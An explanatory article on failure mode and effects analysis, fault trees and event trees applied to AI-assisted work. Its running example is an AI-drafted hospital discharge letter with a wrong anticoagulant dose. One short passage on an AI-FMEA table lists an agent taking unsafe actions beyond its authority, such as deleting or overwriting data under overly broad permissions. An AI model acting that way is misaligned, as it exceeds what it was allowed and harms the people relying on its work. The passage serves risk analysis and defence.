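# Finding and Assessing Failure Modes in AI-Assisted Work

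## What can fail when part of a task is given to an AI system

Failure analysis means finding out how a process can go wrong, preferably before it does. Most of its tools come from engineers who looked after machinery and chemical plants. Leveson (2026) says in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. Hospitals later adopted some of these tools for their own procedures, and people now apply them to AI-assisted workflows. An AI-assisted workflow is a sequence of steps with a purpose, in which an AI system does some of the steps and people or other software do the rest.

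Someone planning to add an AI step to a task wants to know what can go wrong, who would notice, and what would happen next. The AI system's quality determines only part of this. A model that gets one number in a thousand wrong may do a lot of harm if nobody checks its numbers, but none if a colleague checks every one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an updated document collection, an ambiguous prompt or overly broad permissions can undermine an otherwise capable model, and that average benchmark accuracy does not measure these problems.

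### A discharge letter with the wrong dose

In a hypothetical workflow, an AI assistant reads the record of a patient about to leave hospital and drafts the discharge letter, including the drugs and their doses. A doctor checks the draft against the record and signs it, and a pharmacist checks the letter before dispensing. The patient needs 2.5 mg of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, twice a day, but the letter lists 5 mg twice a day. That is a normal dose for many people, but it raises this patient's risk of bleeding.

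That letter can come about in two ways:

- Failure A: the record gives 2.5 mg, and the model copies the wrong dose.
- Failure B: a consultant lowered the dose on yesterday's ward round, nobody entered the change, and the record still gives 5 mg. The model repeats it faithfully.

The two letters are identical. A doctor who compares the draft with the record has a fair chance of catching failure A but almost no chance of catching failure B, because in failure B the draft and the record agree. The pharmacist has only the letter, and 5 mg looks ordinary unless they know more about the patient.

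Hospitals use AI drafts of this kind. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week of April 2025 at a Dutch academic hospital. The live version of the tool there now gives physicians drafts that they must review and edit. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) evaluated a similar arrangement in a 290-bed Japanese hospital. Critical care clinicians in a small Cardiff trial spent 54% less time writing discharge letters, according to Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* (2026).

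The Dutch results appear good. For each pair of summaries, a physician wrote one and GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, generated the other without human editing. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave both kinds a median of 5 out of 5 for correctness, and scored the model's summaries slightly lower for completeness (4.5 against 5). Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and five of those lacked medication details.

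The study is weaker evidence about doses than it looks, though, because the reviewers did not have the full record. They could notice a missing or absurd dose, but were unlikely to notice a 5 where the record had 2.5. They spotted no hallucinated or clinically implausible content, but they could have missed both failures A and B. The study also did not cover the editing that physicians now have to do. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, a content analysis, reports that clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes often change medication dosages. Some of those changes may well correct the software's mistakes.

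### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "failure", "error" and "fault", which people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In failure A, the fault is some weakness in the model or its prompt, the error is the wrong number in the draft, and the failure occurs when the hospital sends the letter with that number in it. If the doctor corrects the draft first, the workflow had an error but did not fail.

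Someone responsible only for the drafting software would describe this differently, and would also be right. For them the wrong draft is already a failure, because their step has handed over something wrong. It depends on where one draws the boundary. Avižienis and colleagues build this into their account: when one component fails, its failure is a fault for whichever component receives its output. Failure B is a chain of this sort. The record-keeping failed yesterday, and today the stale entry is an outside fault for the model. (Usage varies, so it is worth asking what a colleague means; Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error.)

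The most useful term for workflows is "failure mode", a specific way a step can fail to do what it should. *HFMEA*, a guide from the VA National Center for Patient Safety for safety teams in US veterans' hospitals, describes the failure mode as what could go wrong and its cause as why it would go wrong. The effect is what happens as a result of the failure.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
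| Step that fails | Drafting the letter | Keeping the record up to date |
| Failure mode | The draft gives a different dose from the record | The record lacks a change of dose |
| Possible cause | The model picks up a number from an older note | The consultant gave the change aloud and nobody typed it in |
| Effect on the doctor's check | Draft and record disagree | Draft and record agree |
| Effect on the patient | Twice the intended dose | Twice the intended dose |

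Even specialists mix up these columns. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) includes a worked example on dispensing medicines in which one row lists the writing of orders to stop or change a medication as both the step and the failure mode. The actual failure, as an earlier passage of the toolkit makes clear, is that the old drug remains available on the ward. One cause is that the pharmacy delivers 24 hours' worth of doses at a time, and the effect is that a patient may get a drug that a doctor has already stopped. A team that leaves the failure mode vague will have trouble deciding what to check.

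Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a hazard as a state in which conditions can lead to a loss. A patient at home with tablets and instructions to take double the correct dose is in such a state, whether or not any bleeding follows. A hazard can result from a failure, but it can also arise when every step works as designed.

### When no component seems to have failed

Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. The result is an incorrect action, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

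The workflow had no step for checking that the procedure was still in force, and the model's confident wording may have led the technician to assume that someone had checked. Each part might still pass a test on its own. The retrieval software found a document that matched the question, the model turned it into clear instructions, and the technician followed instructions from a tool that the employer had supplied.

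Engineers knew long before language models that a system can fail even when every part works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost when its engines stopped as specified and it fell to the surface at about 50 mph. All its components had performed exactly as designed. Leveson argues that losses from interactions among components that all work as intended are becoming more common and more important. In her account, software usually contributes to losses by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe, and seldom by breaking.

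An obvious objection is that the retrieval tool did fail, because a tool for maintenance work ought to return the procedure that is in force, and this one didn't. Avižienis and colleagues would probably agree, since they judge failure by what a system is for and not by its written specification. If a system meets its specification but still fails its user, the fault is in the specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure.

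Much of this disagreement is about words, but it affects what an analyst finds. All three parts of the maintenance case look sound if the analyst compares each with its specification, but the gap is fairly easy to see if the analyst asks what the technician needs from each part. Failure B also depends on how the task is defined. The model succeeded if its task was to repeat the doses in the record, but failed if its task was to state the doses the patient should take, though it could hardly have done better with that record.

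Pan and colleagues offer a way of keeping several vantage points in view. They sort AI failures into four levels:

- technical components, for example a model that generates unsupported text;
- the operational loop, in which a system chooses tools, checks its work, retries and stops;
- the conduct of an AI agent, meaning whether its actions stay within its authority;
- networks of agents and their governance.

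A severe incident can span several of these levels. A Deloitte Australia report that cited nonexistent references belongs mainly to the first level, as does failure A. Failure B is harder to place because the stale entry comes from people outside the AI system, and nothing in the drafting loop would lead anyone to question it.

### How much a failure matters

Severity is how bad the effect would be. Avižienis and colleagues measure it by comparing the harm from a failure with the benefit of correct service. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as that benefit, and the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger. A clumsy sentence in the letter is a minor failure, but a double dose of a drug that can cause bleeding may be more serious. Failures A and B have the same severity because the patient takes the same tablets in both.

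Occurrence is how often the failure mode happens. For failure A, it depends on the model, the prompt and the layout of the record, while for failure B it depends on how promptly ward staff enter changes. A better model may therefore reduce failure A without reducing failure B.

Detectability is how likely someone is to notice a failure, once it has occurred, before it does harm. If the drafting software cannot open the record and displays a warning, the failure is easy to notice. Neither wrong dose comes with a warning. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method of listing and rating failure modes step by step, teams turn detectability into a detection score. The score is easy to misread because a higher number means the failure is harder to detect. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, for example, heads the column "Likelihood of Detection" but reserves the score of 10 for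 failures that are most likely to escape notice. Failure B should therefore get a higher detection score than failure A.

A barrier is any check, limit or safeguard meant to keep a failure from causing harm. Some are physical. The VA National Center for Patient Safety gives the example of anaesthesia machines whose gas connectors have different threads, so staff can't connect the wrong gas. The letter has two human barriers, the doctor and the pharmacist, but the doctor's check does almost nothing against failure B, an error in the record, because it compares the draft with that record. A barrier against failure B has to use other information, for instance by asking the consultant or comparing the dose with the patient's latest kidney results.

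Containment means limiting how far a failure spreads after it occurs, and how much of it people cannot undo. Pan and colleagues ask of an AI system whether its failures "can be detected, stopped, reversed, or contained", and for the letter the answer changes over time. Before signing it, the doctor can correct one number. Once the drug has been dispensed, someone has to reach the patient. If the patient has taken the tablets for a week, a doctor can only prevent further doses. A flaw in a shared prompt could also put wrong doses into many patients' letters before anyone sees a pattern. Containment does not always require detection. A pharmacist who dispenses one week's supply instead of three months' limits the damage from a wrong dose even if nobody has noticed it.

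### Five approaches and four disputes

People who look for failure modes in a workflow tend to start from one of five places.

- Hospital safety teams and many reliability engineers go through the workflow step by step with FMEA, and Pan and colleagues tabulate AI failures in this way.
- Engineers who estimate probabilities for plants and aircraft often work back from one unwanted event with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that could produce it.
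- System-safety engineers such as Leveson build scenarios by asking who or what controls each part of the system and when each control action would be unsafe, while process engineers have long built theirs from deviations such as "no", "more" or "other than".
- Incident investigators, and the people who keep incident databases, learn failure modes from failures that have already happened.
- Regulators, auditors and managers with many AI uses to sort often assign qualitative risk labels such as "low" or "high".

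They differ on four questions. The first is whether the list of failures includes all the ones that matter. A team that analyses only the drafting software could find failure A but miss failure B, which begins on the ward. The second is whether anyone will notice a failure when it happens, since a doctor who catches a copying mistake may still sign off an outdated dose. The third is whether people can contain the damage in time, for example before the patient takes the tablets. The fourth is whether scores or probabilities rank risks better than labels do. A hospital might score failure B 240 out of 1,000 or call it "high", and it is not obvious which would better help the staff decide what to fix first.

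## Going through the workflow step by step: failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in a 1949 US military procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Engineers still maintain it as a standard, most recently in SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026).

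The best argument for FMEA is that a team can do it before anything has gone wrong. It requires people who know the work but no failure data, so it suits an AI tool that an organisation has never used. The team also has to look at every step, including the dull ones that everyone assumes are fine. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy*, a report on introducing a new radiotherapy technique, credits its FMEA with starting an open discussion between professions. Some team members had not helped design the workflow, so they saw it afresh.

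*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) compares an AI model to a proton therapy machine, which has an almost uncountable number of parts that might fail at any time. Such machines are often one-off prototypes, yet clinics treat patients with them safely because the surrounding process catches the failures. On this view, a hospital can analyse a workflow with an AI step in it without understanding how the model works internally, as long as it knows what goes in, what comes out, and what happens when the output is wrong.

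### From a map of the process to a ranked list

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) is a good worked example. It covers the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that uses a CT scan and a doctor's prescription to plan how to aim radiation at cervical cancer.

A team starts by mapping the process. Kisling and colleagues mapped 30 steps, from the CT scan to the physician's approval of the plan. People carry out many of these steps, such as positioning the patient or typing in the prescription. Teams list failures only for the steps on the map, so a map of the discharge workflow that begins with the AI assistant, for example, would leave out failure B.

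The team should include people who do the different parts of the work. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a group of seven from several professions at a UK hospital, one of them acting as facilitator. The members scored the failure modes separately and then met to agree on the final scores. Kisling and colleagues had a narrower team of three physicists to list and score the failure modes, though six prospective users, all physicists from hospitals in South Africa and Botswana, checked that the list fitted their clinics.

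For each step, the team writes down what could go wrong, why, what would follow, and which existing checks might catch it. Kisling and colleagues found 68 failure modes with 113 causes between them. The team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10:

- Severity (S) runs from no effect to a catastrophe.
- Occurrence (O) runs from very rare to almost inevitable. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, which comes from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, 1 means less often than once in 10,000 times and 10 means more often than once in 20.
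- Detection (D) runs from a failure that someone will almost certainly notice to one that will probably slip through.

Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team works through the failure modes starting with the highest. Multiplying ratings has arithmetic flaws, and raters often disagree on the scores, but the number gives the team a starting point.

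Many teams also set a threshold above which they must act on a failure. One common choice is 125, the product of three middling scores of 5, while Kisling and colleagues gave special attention to failures scoring 200 or more. These thresholds are conventions, and teams that apply them strictly can miss a rare catastrophe. For example, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 5 scores only 100. Kisling and colleagues therefore also reviewed the 22 rows with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever their RPN.

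After making changes, the team rates the failures again. Kisling and colleagues had added several checks to the planning software. For example, a second algorithm repeats some of the calculations by a different method, and the software flags the plan for human review if the results disagree. The team estimated how effective each check would be, assuming that a very effective one would still miss 20% of the failures that had previously gone unnoticed, a moderately effective one 50%, and a somewhat effective one 80%. With the checks in place, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68, and the number of rows at 200 or above fell from 15 to 7. The whole improvement came from lower detection scores, which rested on the team's own estimates, so a hospital would still have to find out whether the checks work that well.

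Researchers differ on whether to count existing checks in the first round of rating. Mercolli and colleagues leave them out so that faith in a familiar check doesn't bias the scores. Kisling and colleagues instead assumed the clinic would carry out its ordinary plan review.

### The wrong dose in two rows

The ratings for the two wrong doses in the discharge letter might look like this. The scores are illustrative and take the doctor's and pharmacist's checks into account.

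| | Failure A: dose miscopied from the record | Failure B: record out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checks | The doctor compares the draft with the record | The pharmacist may query the dose |
| Severity | 8 | 8 |
| Occurrence | 5 | 4 |
| Detection | 4 | 9 |
| RPN | 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 | 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 |

Failure B ranks well above the other failure, although it is rarer and does the same harm. Its higher rank comes entirely from its detection score, which is visible only because B has its own row.

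Suppose the team had written a single row for "wrong dose in letter". The severity would still be 8, and the occurrence might be 6, since the row now covers both causes. For detection, the team would probably think of the doctor who checks every draft and choose 4, which gives 192. The row would then look like a copying problem, and the obvious remedies would be a better model or a reminder to doctors to compare the numbers carefully. Neither would correct an outdated record. A more pessimistic colleague might insist on a 9 for detection, which would raise the score to 432, but the team still couldn't tell from the row what to fix.

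Scoring A and B in separate rows shows that they need different remedies. A better model might lower A's occurrence score from 5 to 3 and its RPN to 96, but B's RPN would stay at 288. If the ward had the consultant confirm the drug list before discharge, B's detection score might fall from 9 to 4 and its RPN to 128.

Kisling and colleagues scored causes separately for this reason, and their results include a real example of the same pattern. The planning software has to find the isocentre, the point where the beams are aimed, from three markers on the outside of the patient's body. It can get this wrong because other objects on the scan look like markers (an RPN of 504), because the algorithm makes a mistake (288), or because the markers lie outside the scan (216). At first, all three causes had a detection score of 8. Once the second algorithm checked the result, the last two causes dropped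 out of the top ten, but stray objects stayed at the top with 315. If one algorithm mistakes a loose wire for a marker, the other may well do the same. If the team had used a single row for "wrong isocentre", it could easily have missed that its new check was weakest against the most frequent cause.

### Rating the AI step

Mercolli and colleagues show what happens when one of the steps is a model that the users know little about. Their simplified workflow produces a medical image, passes it to an AI system that might mark tumours, and has physicians interpret the result and decide on treatment. They give three causes for a faulty prediction:

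| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A hardware failure is rare and easy to notice. Improper input, such as an image of a kind the model can't handle, tends to produce output that looks wrong. A model that isn't robust may fail to mark a tumour on an ordinary scan, and nothing in the result would alert anyone to the error.

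The 240 mostly reflects a lack of information about the model. Mercolli and colleagues assumed that the clinic knows nothing about the model's robustness, certification or interpretability, and so has to treat it as unreliable. They argue that vendors should document how they tested robustness and share this with users, who otherwise have to assume the worst. Even without that information, the table is of some use, because it shows that the clinic should focus on how physicians interpret the output rather than on spare hardware.

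A team new to AI may struggle to think of failure modes at all. Pan and colleagues provide a table to start from, which they call an AI-FMEA. It contains 12 failure modes spread over their four levels, from technical components to networks of agents, with typical causes, signals and controls for each. Four of them, somewhat condensed, are:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
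|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Component | New users, policies or documents | More errors on a fixed set of test cases | Monitoring and re-evaluation |
| Tool failure | Component or loop | Timeouts, changed interfaces | A spike in tool errors | Health checks, automatic cut-outs |
| Unsafe action | Loop or conduct | Too many permissions, no way to undo | An attempt to delete or overwrite something | Minimal permissions, confirmation, rollback |
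| Information loss between agents | Network | Repeated summarising | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Fewer handoffs, with source excerpts attached |

The table has no scores. It lists signals instead of a detection score, and these are arguably more useful early on, because a team that can't name any signal for a failure already knows that its detection score should be high. For unsupported text, Pan and colleagues list missing citations and contradictions with the source as signals. Software that looked for such contradictions could catch failure A but not failure B, and none of the 12 rows is about a hospital record that staff forgot to update. A ready-made list can remind a team of possible failures, but the team still has to go through its own workflow.

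Some failures begin long before anyone uses the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the development of a machine-learning model, which it treats as a manufacturing process with 11 steps, from requests for data to feedback from the deployed model. Most of its authors work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles. Their examples include data that arrive so late that the season has changed, a test set that gives false reassurance because it overlaps with the training data, and a deployed model that can't be returned to its previous version. Their template already lists failure modes, causes and good practice for each step, and includes prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to help users find more.

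The template was largely untried in 2025, and Schmitt and colleagues said they still had to demonstrate its benefits. A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), *The ML FMEA in Action*, describes applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system, and another step for building the ground truth or reward signals that a model learns from. It also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous for machine learning. A gap in the training data, for instance, arises once and then affects every prediction, so people could reasonably disagree about how to rate its occurrence. A hospital that buys its drafting software can't fill in such a template, but it can ask the vendor for a completed one.

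Teams can also use the ratings after launch to sort the failures that monitoring finds. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, did this for an early-stage AI system that performs an audit procedure. They kept severity and probability but replaced detection with the breadth and duration of a failure's effects, which makes sense once a monitor has found the failure. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, their rules sent 243 critical findings to people for review and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. However, sorting helps only with failures that monitors find, and theirs could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

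### Where the occurrence ratings come from

A team can begin an FMEA using only its members' judgement, then replace some of the guesses with counts. Kisling and colleagues ran their software on about 500 old CT scans. If an algorithm failed twice, they gave that failure an occurrence score of 6, which stands for a rate below 0.5%. When a failure never appeared, they went back to estimating from experience, which was sensible because zero failures in 500 scans is still compatible with a true rate of around 0.6%.

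A hospital could do the same for failure A by running the drafting software on a few hundred old records and counting the doses that differ. Published error rates can give a first impression. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a written summary. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers compared every summary with a human-checked transcript. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

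| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of that type with an average severity of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Given these figures, it seems best to keep the error types in separate rows of an FMEA, since omissions are usually mild and frequent while hallucinations are rarer and more often serious. A team still shouldn't ignore omissions, which were so frequent that they made up 60% of the serious errors. The rows also have to be fairly narrow. The typical consultation produced between one and six omissions, depending on the product, so "the summary leaves something out" would get the maximum occurrence score of 10 for all seven scribes. A buyer would learn more from a row such as "the summary leaves out a change of medication".

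Such numbers carry over to the discharge assistant only to a limited extent. Draper and colleagues collected the summaries between August 2024 and January 2025, so current products may do better, and real patients are less predictable than actors following a script. A scribe also works from a conversation, whereas the discharge assistant works from a record. The error counts come from drafts that no clinician had corrected, so they are evidence of occurrence but not of detection.

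The frequency of Failure B has to come from a different source, since testing the software can't show how often ward staff forget to enter a change. Some hospitals use their own error reports. In *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, Rassiah, Su and colleagues (2020) drew on a local database of errors when they rated frequencies. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) set up terminals where staff could report any of 23 failure modes from an earlier analysis, to find out whether the reports would give accurate rates.

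### What radiotherapy teams found

The largest of these analyses again examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, which by then could also outline organs and tumours on the scan, a task called contouring. Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021), in *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, brought together physicists, radiation therapists, physicians, the software's developers and others for twenty 90-minute meetings. They discussed 290 failure modes, averaging about six minutes on each. Of these, 164 also occur when people plan treatments by hand, and the automation introduced the other 126.

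De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* that the largest group of failure modes lay in the steps where people edit, review and upload the contours. Steps with a lot of manual handling naturally produce more entries, so a long list doesn't by itself make a step dangerous. But the scores also suggested that human involvement was a concern. Nealon and colleagues traced the ten highest-ranked failures to software errors, operator errors, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

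Twenty-one failure modes exceeded the group's threshold of 125, so the group removed unnecessary data entry from the software and changed the training to stress reviewing the output. After rescoring, the mean RPN fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the maximum from 486 to 288. Nealon and colleagues conclude that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk. The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because a lower score after a training course reflects the raters' belief that the training will work. The team also included the software's developers, and Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment, paid for part of the study.

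*Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues, 2025) gives the finding about human review some independent support. Eight European centres rated a hypothetical workflow in which software does everything and a person reviews the result at the end. They gave the highest risk to automatic contouring and to the manual review itself. They worried that reviewers would find automation errors hard to recognise and would lose the skill to judge the output, and they considered the technical parts fairly safe. These are opinions about a workflow that did not yet exist. Even so, a check such as "a doctor checks the draft" is a step that can itself fail, so it needs its own rows as well as an entry in the column for existing checks.

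### One failure at a time

CSIRO notes that an FMEA is only as good as the team doing it, and studies of the method have found that teams overlook failures. Even a perfect team would be limited by the worksheet, because each row describes a single failure and the rows aren't connected.

In Kisling and colleagues' analysis, one row covers a physician approving the plan without a thorough review, with an RPN of 300. That review is supposed to catch the badly shaped beams listed in other rows. If the physician is in a hurry, a badly shaped beam is more likely to reach the patient, but its detection score stays the same. Mercolli and colleagues' table has a similar gap. Faulty AI output appears as a failure in one part and as a cause of misinterpretation in another, and the team rates each without reference to the other.

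The discharge workflow could go wrong in this way on an understaffed Friday afternoon. The ward falls behind with its record-keeping, the doctor signs letters after a glance, and the pharmacist has no time to query an ordinary-looking dose. A single staff shortage makes failure B more frequent and both failures harder to detect. A team could add a row for understaffing but would have trouble scoring it, because understaffing does its harm by making the failures in the other rows more likely or harder to detect.

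Some failures arise between components that each work correctly, such as the superseded procedure in Pan and colleagues' maintenance case. These are also awkward to enter in an FMEA table, because they don't clearly belong in any single row. CSIRO lists complex system-level failures among those FMEA is poorly suited to find, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise contrasts FMEA's focus on individual components with methods that start from an unwanted event.

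Mercolli and colleagues therefore follow the physicists' association in combining FMEA with a fault tree, which starts from harm to the patient and works back to its possible causes.

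## Working back from the harm: fault trees and probabilities

An FMEA table lists failures one at a time, while a fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to a particular harm. To build the tree, the analyst picks one unwanted event, asks what would have to go wrong for it to happen, and then asks the same about each answer, stopping at events whose frequency someone can count or estimate. Once the tree has probabilities, it also shows how much harm each barrier prevents. People who favour fault trees can fairly say that no other approach shows both the combinations and the effect of each barrier. An FMEA team can give the doctor's check a good detection score, for instance, but nobody can work out from that score how many more patients would get the wrong dose without the check.

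Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 to assess the safety of a missile launch control system, and Boeing began using it for civil aircraft in 1966, according to CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A review group later advised the commission to use such trees more widely, which led to the commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

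NASA took longer to accept probability estimates. Its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Discouraged, the agency turned to FMEA and other qualitative methods, and returned to quantitative analysis only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Gates, basic events and cut sets

The unwanted event at the top of a fault tree is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are the ones the analyst doesn't break down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it happens. A barrier appears in the tree as a failure event, such as "the doctor misses the mistake".

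If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, the probabilities are:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For small probabilities, the OR formula gives almost the same answer as adding them. Two events with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 give 0.0298 by the formula and 0.03 by addition.

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that are enough to cause the top event together, but not if any one of them is missing. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. To estimate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events within each minimal cut set and adds the products. This works well if the events are independent and rare.

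### The wrong dose as a tree

For the discharge letter, the top event is that the pharmacy dispenses a wrong dose. The figures here are illustrative. The model miscopies the dose in 6 of every 1,000 drafts (failure A), and the record is out of date for 4 of every 1,000 drafts (failure B). The doctor misses 30% of copying mistakes but every outdated dose, because the draft agrees with the record. The pharmacist misses 20% of errors of either kind.

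- The pharmacy dispenses a wrong dose if either of these happens (OR):
  - Failure A gets through, which requires all three of these (AND):
    - the model miscopies the dose (0.006)
    - the doctor misses it (0.3)
    - the pharmacist misses it (0.2)
  - Failure B gets through, which requires all three of these (AND):
    - the record is out of date (0.004)
    - the doctor misses it (1)
    - the pharmacist misses it (0.2)

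Failure A: 0.006 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00036

Failure B: 0.004 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.0008

Top event: 0.00036 + 0.0008 = 0.00116

That is about 11.6 wrong doses per 10,000 letters. Outdated records account for 40% of the wrong drafts but 69% of the wrong doses, because a copying mistake has to get past both the doctor and the pharmacist, while an outdated record only has to get past the pharmacist. The doctor always misses an outdated record, so that event doesn't make the combination any less likely and drops out of the cut set.

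An analyst might draw a single branch for "the draft is wrong", with a probability of 0.01, and multiply it by the doctor's 0.3 and the pharmacist's 0.2. The result is 6 per 10,000, about half the right answer, because 0.3 is the doctor's miss rate for copying mistakes only. A hospital that had measured that rate by planting copying mistakes in drafts could easily apply it to all errors. Averaged over both kinds of error, the doctor's miss rate is 0.58, and with that figure the single branch also gives 11.6 per 10,000.

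With the two branches separate, it's easy to see what each barrier is worth and what various changes would achieve:

| Change to the workflow | Wrong doses from A, per 10,000 letters | Wrong doses from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| The doctor stops checking | 12.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| The pharmacist stops checking | 18.0 | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| The model makes half as many copying mistakes | 1.8 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
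| The doctor catches every copying mistake | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| The consultant confirms the drug list, which corrects three-quarters of outdated records | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

The doctor's check prevents 8.4 wrong doses per 10,000 letters, and the pharmacist's prevents 46.4. Even if the doctor caught every copying mistake, 8 wrong doses per 10,000 letters would remain, which is more than the hurried analyst predicted for the current workflow.

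A check isn't a second barrier if it relies on the same faulty source as the work. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a real case in which two computations on a satellite catalogue, using different programming languages and data structures, agreed on seven counts for publication. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both computations had imported the same constants, which were based on a misreading of the catalogue's status codes. The team then corrected the constants from the documentation but still misread two codes, and its new checks also missed the error.

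### Following a failure forwards

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Each path ends in an outcome, such as safe shutdown or core damage. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its events, each conditional on the events before it.

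For 10,000 discharge letters, the event trees for the two failures give:

| | Copying mistake (A) | Outdated record (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with the error | 60 | 40 |
| The doctor corrects it | 42 | 0 |
| The pharmacist stops it | 14.4 | 32 |
| The pharmacy dispenses the wrong dose | 3.6 | 8 |

The last row repeats the fault tree's result, but the rows above it are new. More than two-thirds of the wrong doses that the pharmacist stops come from outdated records. A hospital would want to know that before cutting back the pharmacist's check because the AI drafts had improved. An event tree also separates outcomes that differ in severity, such as a correction on the ward, a delay at the pharmacy and a week of wrong tablets. Analysts often use both, with a fault tree to estimate the probability at a particular branch of the event tree.

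### One cause that defeats several barriers

For failure A, the tree multiplies the doctor's miss rate by the pharmacist's, which is correct only if their misses are independent. The understaffed Friday afternoon is a reason to doubt that they are.

Suppose one letter in five goes out when the hospital is short of staff. At those times the doctor misses 70% of copying mistakes and the pharmacist 60%. The rest of the time they miss 20% and 10%. Their average miss rates are still 30% and 20%, exactly as before, but the probability that both miss the same mistake is now:

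0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10

With independent checks it would be 0.06. Failure A therefore gets through 6 times per 10,000 letters instead of 3.6, although none of the averages has changed. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(doctor misses) × P(pharmacist misses, given that the doctor missed)

In this example the conditional probability is one third rather than 0.2, because nearly half of the mistakes that get past the doctor do so when the hospital is short-staffed, although only a fifth of the letters go out then. Understaffing is a common-cause failure, a single cause that defeats several steps or barriers at once. A team that identifies such a cause can give it its own place in the tree, which would be awkward in an FMEA table.

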